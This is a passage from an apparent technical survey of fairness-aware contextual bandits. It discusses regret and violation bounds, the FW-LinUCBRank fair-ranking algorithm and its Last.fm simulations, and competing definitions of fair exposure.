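Their guarantee depends on the comparison policy. If that policy never takes an action with a positive cost, both the regret and the total violation grow like √(T·U_T) up to logarithmic factors, where U_T bounds the oracle's total squared error. If the policy only has to keep its expected cost at or below zero in each round, it can mix actions with positive and negative costs, and both bounds rise to order T^(3/4)·U_T^(1/4). If U_T is constant, cutting the bound on average violation tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds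 in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second.

When costs are never negative, Sarkar and Sinha also allow a comparison policy that only has to stay within a total budget B_T. The regret is again of order √(T·U_T), but the bound on spending contains the term B_T·ln T, so the system may overspend by a logarithmic factor.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to fairness between suppliers. For instance, a film platform must maximise total revenue while earning each provider a minimum average revenue across all kinds of user. There are finitely many kinds of user, and the platform knows how common each one is. In every round, it solves a linear program based on its current estimates.

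If the platform uses optimistic estimates throughout, its regret grows only like (ln T)², but its total shortfall below the minimums grows like √T, ignoring logarithms. If it uses pessimistic estimates for the minimums, the shortfall grows like (ln T)² and the regret like √T, again ignoring logarithms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep the sum of regret and shortfall below order √T on every problem close to a small example with three actions and three contexts. In that example, any algorithm that performs consistently across problems must have regret that grows at least like ln T.

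Without contexts, constant regret is possible, because the minimums force the platform to keep showing every provider's films, so it learns about all of them without using extra rounds. With at least two kinds of user and three providers, the best policy never shows at least one provider's films to at least one kind of user, and the platform has to use rounds to check that leaving them out is right.

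These rates are relevant to whether CBCR could also achieve logarithmic regret on easy problems, but they do not settle it. The fast rates depend on a linear objective and a finite set of contexts, where the optimum lies at a corner that the system can identify exactly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also sum the expected shortfall from every round without letting a later surplus offset it, whereas CBCR's objective depends only on the final average. So neither their fast rates nor their lower bound carries over directly to a concave objective.

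## Fair ranking: the algorithm, its guarantee and its tests

Most recommendation services show an ordered list, and users pay more attention to the top of it. Suppose a music service predicts that every listener will like one track with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.50. If it sorts tracks by predicted value, the first track always ranks above the second. Under one standard model of attention, the first track then gets 59% more attention than the second, although its predicted value is only 2% higher. In *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) argue that ordinary bandit algorithms can lead to a winner-takes-all allocation, which is unfair to the artists, writers and sellers who benefit from being seen.

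An item's exposure is the probability that a user sees it. Fairness of exposure means sharing exposure among items, or among the people who produce them, by a stated criterion. Do and colleagues treat it as a CBCR problem in which each action is a whole ranking.

### Exposure as a reward

Ranking m items produces m + 1 rewards. The first m are the exposures of the items, and the last is user utility. Do and colleagues connect these rewards to the ranking with the position-based model. In this model, the chance b_k(x) that user x looks at position k depends on the position and the user but not on the items shown. If v_i(x) is the probability that user x likes item i after seeing it, user utility is the sum over items of v_i(x) times the exposure of item i. This is the expected number of items that the user sees and likes.

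Their main objective is

f(z) = z_{m+1} − β · (1/2m) · Σ_i Σ_j |z_i − z_j|,

where z_{m+1} is average user utility and z₁ to z_m are the items' average exposures. The double sum is a version of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For three tracks with exposures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the term multiplied by β is 0.53, and for equal exposures it is 0. Because f applies to averages, the service can even things out over many rankings.

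Each ranking is a possible action. With 50 items and 10 visible positions there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ rankings, so an algorithm such as FW-SquareCB could not give each one its own probability.

### From known preferences to learned ones

Two earlier papers from the same group dealt with the ranking part of the problem. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) assumed that the platform had already estimated everyone's preferences and could compute all rankings together. They treated exposure as the producer's utility and maximised a concave function of user and producer utilities. The concave function gives diminishing returns, so one more view adds more when a producer has ten views than when they have ten million (Do and Usunier, 2023, *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*).

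Written out directly, this problem has one variable for each combination of user, item and position, or about 12 billion for 1,900 users and 2,500 items. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied Frank-Wolfe and proved that each step needs only one sort per user.

In *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure*, Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022) study a setting where users arrive one at a time. Their method is given each user's preferences but not how often each user will visit, and it produces each ranking when the user arrives. The expected gap to the optimum falls as 1/√t, compared with 1/t for the offline method. In their tests, however, the online method did better for roughly the first 1,000 passes through the users, with the same amount of computation per pass.

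Do and colleagues removed the remaining assumption, that the system knows what users like. They describe their algorithm, FW-LinUCBRank, as the first contextual bandit algorithm with a regret guarantee for fair ranking.

### Score the items, then sort them

FW-LinUCBRank assumes that v_i(x) is a weighted sum of d known features of the user and item, with the same unknown weights for all items. As in FW-LinUCB, it estimates the weights by ridge regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives an optimistic value v̂_i. The score of item i is

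(∂f/∂z_{m+1}) · v̂_i + ∂f/∂z_i,

with both slopes taken at the running average. The first term is the item's optimistic value times the current weight on user utility. The second is a bonus or penalty for the exposure the item has had so far. The system ranks the items by score and shows the top ones.

For example, let f be user utility minus ½Σ(z_i − z̄)², where z_i is item i's exposure and z̄ is the mean exposure across items. The weight on utility is then 1, and the exposure term for item i is z̄ − z_i. Suppose the system already knows the values.

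| Item | Exposure so far | Value to this user | Exposure term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 1.0 |

Item 3 goes on top, although this user likes it least. If users always look at the first position, look at the second position half of the time and never look at the third, this ranking has a utility of 1.0, compared with 1.3 for the ranking by value.

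The reversal is temporary. If every user had these values, the exposures would settle at about 0.63, 0.53 and 0.33, where all three scores equal 0.77. Average utility would then be 1.20, and f would be 1.17, compared with an f of 1.05 for ranking by value alone and 1.15 for exactly equal exposure. The better items still end up with more exposure because they contribute more to user utility.

With the Gini objective, the exposure term is β times the difference between the share of items with more exposure and the share with less. With 50 items and β = 1, it ranges from 0.98 for the least-seen item to −0.98 for the most-seen. Values lie between 0 and 1, so once the estimates are accurate, the least-seen item ranks above the most-seen one whatever the user's taste. The Gini objective has kinks where exposures tie, so the system smooths it as described earlier and computes the gradient with a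 method from *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022).

### Why the system need not know the position weights

Sorting works because the Frank-Wolfe step maximises the sum of each item's score times its exposure. Swapping a lower-scoring item with a higher-scoring one directly below it changes this sum by the difference in scores times b_k − b_{k+1}, which is never negative as long as users are at least as likely to look at the higher position. The sorted order is therefore best for every set of non-increasing position weights, so the system does not need to know them. The weights can even differ arbitrarily between users, whereas earlier work on bandits in the position-based model assumed known weights that were the same for everybody.

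However, the system must observe which items the user saw, both to update the average exposures and to avoid counting an unseen item as disliked. Do and colleagues note that this is possible in phone news feeds and dating apps, which show one post or profile at a time. On a web page listing ten titles, the system can't tell which ones the user saw, so the service would have to estimate the position weights. They think existing methods for this could probably be combined with their algorithm, but they do not try it.

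The position-based model also rules out some common behaviour, because it assumes that the chance of seeing a position does not depend on the items above it. For example, a listener who stops scrolling after finding a good track is less likely to see the fifth position when the first four tracks are good.

### The guarantee

Theorem 5 bounds the scalar regret of FW-LinUCBRank. Combined with the reduction, it gives a regret R_T of order

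d·k̄·ln(T/δ)/√T

with probability at least 1 − δ, where k̄ is the number of positions that users can see. The factor k̄ is less of a burden than it looks, because user utility adds up the likes from all k̄ positions. Per position, the bound does not grow with the length of the list.

The number of items does not appear either. Applied to m + 1 unrelated rewards, FW-LinUCB would have to learn d(m + 1) coefficients, or 25,010 with d = 10 features and m = 2,500 items. FW-LinUCBRank learns only 10, because the system observes exposures directly and all the items' values depend on the same d weights.

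This simplified bound leaves out the constant L, which limits how steep f can be and can depend on the number of items, m. For the Gini objective with β = 1, L is about 4.2 with 50 items and about 29 with 2,500. The guarantee therefore weakens roughly in proportion to √m, unless the designer reduces β.

### The tests on Last.fm data

Do and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from the music service Last.fm, with artists as the items. The data show how often 1,892 users listened to 17,632 artists. The smaller test keeps the 50 most active users and the 50 most popular artists, with 10 visible positions, and runs for 5 million rounds. The larger test has about 1,900 users and 2,500 artists and runs for 1 million rounds. They repeated each simulation with 10 random seeds.

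The listening data contain no reactions to rankings, so they had to simulate the clicks. They factorised the table of listening counts, which gives each user and each artist a short list of numbers, and used the dot product of the two lists as the probability of a click. The features are the products of each of the user's numbers with each of the artist's numbers. A weighted sum of these features equals the click probability exactly, so the linear assumption holds by construction.

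There were three baselines:

- LinUCBRank ranks by optimistic value alone and ignores fairness. It is the same as FW-LinUCBRank with f equal to user utility.
- Unbiased-LinUCBRank reduces the uncertainty bonus of items that users have already seen often. It uses a fairness module that Masoud Mansoury and others proposed in 2021.
- FairLearn requires the system to select each item in at least a set share of rounds. Do and colleagues adapted it to contexts and rankings by filling the positions one after another.

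In the smaller test with β = 1, FW-LinUCBRank reached the highest value of the objective f. Unbiased-LinUCBRank also did well at first, but its objective value started to fall after about 10,000 rounds. Do and colleagues note that it is not designed to converge to the best trade-off. Its objective value probably fell because its fairness correction acts only on the uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the system learns, so the ranking gradually returns to one based on value alone.

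None of the baselines is designed to maximise f, so their lower scores on it are expected, and comparing trade-offs is more informative. Do and colleagues varied β for their algorithm and the required share for FairLearn, then plotted user utility against inequality. After 5 million rounds, FW-LinUCBRank gave users much higher utility than FairLearn at every level of inequality, and it removed inequality almost entirely with little loss of utility. It also had better trade-offs in the larger test, although the algorithms may not have converged there. FairLearn is at some disadvantage because its rule concerns how often the system selects an item, whereas the plots measure exposure, which also depends on the item's position.

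Five million rounds with 50 users means 100,000 visits per user, far more than any real listener would make. The larger test is more realistic, with about 530 visits per user. In that test, FW-LinUCBRank converged in about 5,000 rounds on the Gini objective and about 500 on the sum of the square roots of the exposures.

The tests are harder to reproduce because the main text gives the position weights as log 2/(1 + log k), while the appendix gives 1/log₂(1 + k). If the first formula uses natural logarithms, a user sees an average of 3.1 items per visit under it and 4.5 under the second. The weights fall at a similar rate under both formulas, so the difference probably does not affect which algorithm does best.

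Theorem 5 also requires the ridge penalty λ to be at least D_X²·k̄, where D_X bounds the length of an item's feature vector. The tests use λ = 0.1 with 10 positions, which meets this condition only if D_X is at most 0.1. Given how the features are built, every click probability would then have to be below 10%, which is unlikely for the most active users and most popular artists. The tests therefore show that the algorithm works in simulation, but the simulation probably does not meet the theorem's conditions.

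### Whether equal average exposure is fair

The Gini term in f is smallest when all items have the same exposure, however good they are. Many researchers instead want exposure proportional to merit, usually measured by an item's average value to users. Do and colleagues would reply that f is flexible and equal exposure is only one option. Usunier and colleagues had already used an objective that penalises departures from merit-weighted exposure.

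That objective is harder to use when the system is still learning preferences. In CBCR, f must be a known function of the average rewards. An item's average value to all users is not one of these rewards, because the system gets feedback only from users who saw the item. The designer would therefore have to fix the merit targets in advance or extend the method.

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues construct examples in which merit weighting leaves users worse off and makes exposure more unequal than their concave objective does, for every setting of that objective's parameters. When the system enforces merit weighting strictly and there are many items, users lose about a sixth of their total utility. The researchers also found a milder case of the same problem in the Last.fm data. These results seem a good reason not to treat proportional exposure as the default, though they don't answer someone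 who thinks that better work deserves a larger audience.

Do and colleagues average exposure over time, in line with earlier work on fair ranking, so a long gap in an artist's exposure may hardly affect the objective. If an artist has an average exposure of 0.1 after a million rounds and then gets none for the next 10,000, the average only falls to 0.099, but the gap might matter to an artist who needs a regular income. Earlier bandit methods often avoided this problem by constraining the selection probabilities in every round.

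An item's average exposure over all users can also hide differences between groups. A job advert could get its fair share of exposure and still reach mostly men. Usunier and colleagues propose an objective that penalises differences in an item's exposure between groups of users. On Last.fm data, with users grouped by gender, their method came close to perfect balance with very little loss to users.

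How much utility users lose when items are treated fairly depends on the users' tastes. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) studies a platform that recommends one item to each user and maximises the utility of the worst-off user, subject to fairness for items. With two groups of users whose tastes are exactly opposite, the loss is smallest when the groups are equally large and grows as one group outnumbers the other. If all users like the same items, item fairness means recommending less-liked items to some of them. Users may therefore have lost little in the Last.fm tests partly because musical tastes vary, and losses should be larger on a service whose users have more similar tastes.

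Greenwood and colleagues also find that, in the worst case, item fairness can make a platform recommend the least popular items to users whose preferences it does not know. Something similar could happen with FW-LinUCBRank, because the exposure terms decide most of the ranking when the predicted values for a new user are close together. In their test on a recommender for scientific preprints, item fairness did not, on average, increase the loss caused by poor estimates, so the worst case may be rare.

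The designer has to choose f and β before knowing what users like. In the offline setting, a designer can compute the trade-off curve first and then pick a point on it, but in the bandit setting the curve depends on preferences the system has not yet learned. Do and colleagues suggest choosing from a small family of objectives by varying β, and they leave open how to combine the algorithm with methods for eliciting f from people.

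### Other definitions of fair treatment

Later work has also tried changing what the system learns from, rather than its objective. In *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation*, Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof (2024) study cascading bandits. These algorithms assume that a user reads down the list, clicks the first attractive item and stops, so a click shows which items the user saw. The researchers found that the algorithms' exploration does not produce fair exposure in the long run.

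Mansoury and colleagues give more credit for clicks further down the list and a larger penalty to items that users ignore near the top. With their logarithmic weights, a click in tenth place counts about 3.5 times as much as one in first place. The method improved exposure fairness on two datasets without reducing accuracy. They also prove a regret bound. Unlike FW-LinUCBRank, the method does not let the designer specify a trade-off between users and items for it to converge to.

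Under the definition of fairness in Zhang and Wang (2026), *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, one item may have a higher selection probability than another only if its true expected reward is higher for that user. This conflicts directly with compensating items for past exposure. The condition must hold for every possible context and in every round, with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows. They argue that aggregate criteria can conceal unfair treatment in rare contexts. In their linear setting, the requirement modestly increases the best achievable total regret, from order ln T to order (ln T)².

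FW-LinUCBRank would break this rule whenever it puts a less valued item on top, as it does with item 3 in the example. But the rule still allows a winner-takes-all outcome. Once the estimates establish that one track is worth 0.51 to every listener and another 0.50, the system may play only the first. A platform must therefore decide whether it owes producers a share of the audience or only a ranking that never favours a worse item.

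In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) study fairness to the people about whom the system makes decisions. They require the probability of choosing an action to change only gradually with the context, so that similar people have similar chances. FW-LinUCBRank does not guarantee this because it sorts the items without randomising, so a tiny difference between two users can reverse the order of two items with nearly equal scores.

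Gradual change can take many rounds to learn. With two actions and linear rewards, the best possible total regret over T rounds is of order √T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for contexts with d ≥ 4 dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, cutting the average regret tenfold would take about a billion times as many rounds, compared with about a hundred times as many for FW-LinUCBRank. The two regrets are defined against different optimal policies, but the comparison suggests that a guarantee for each user can be much harder to achieve than one for the average exposure of items.
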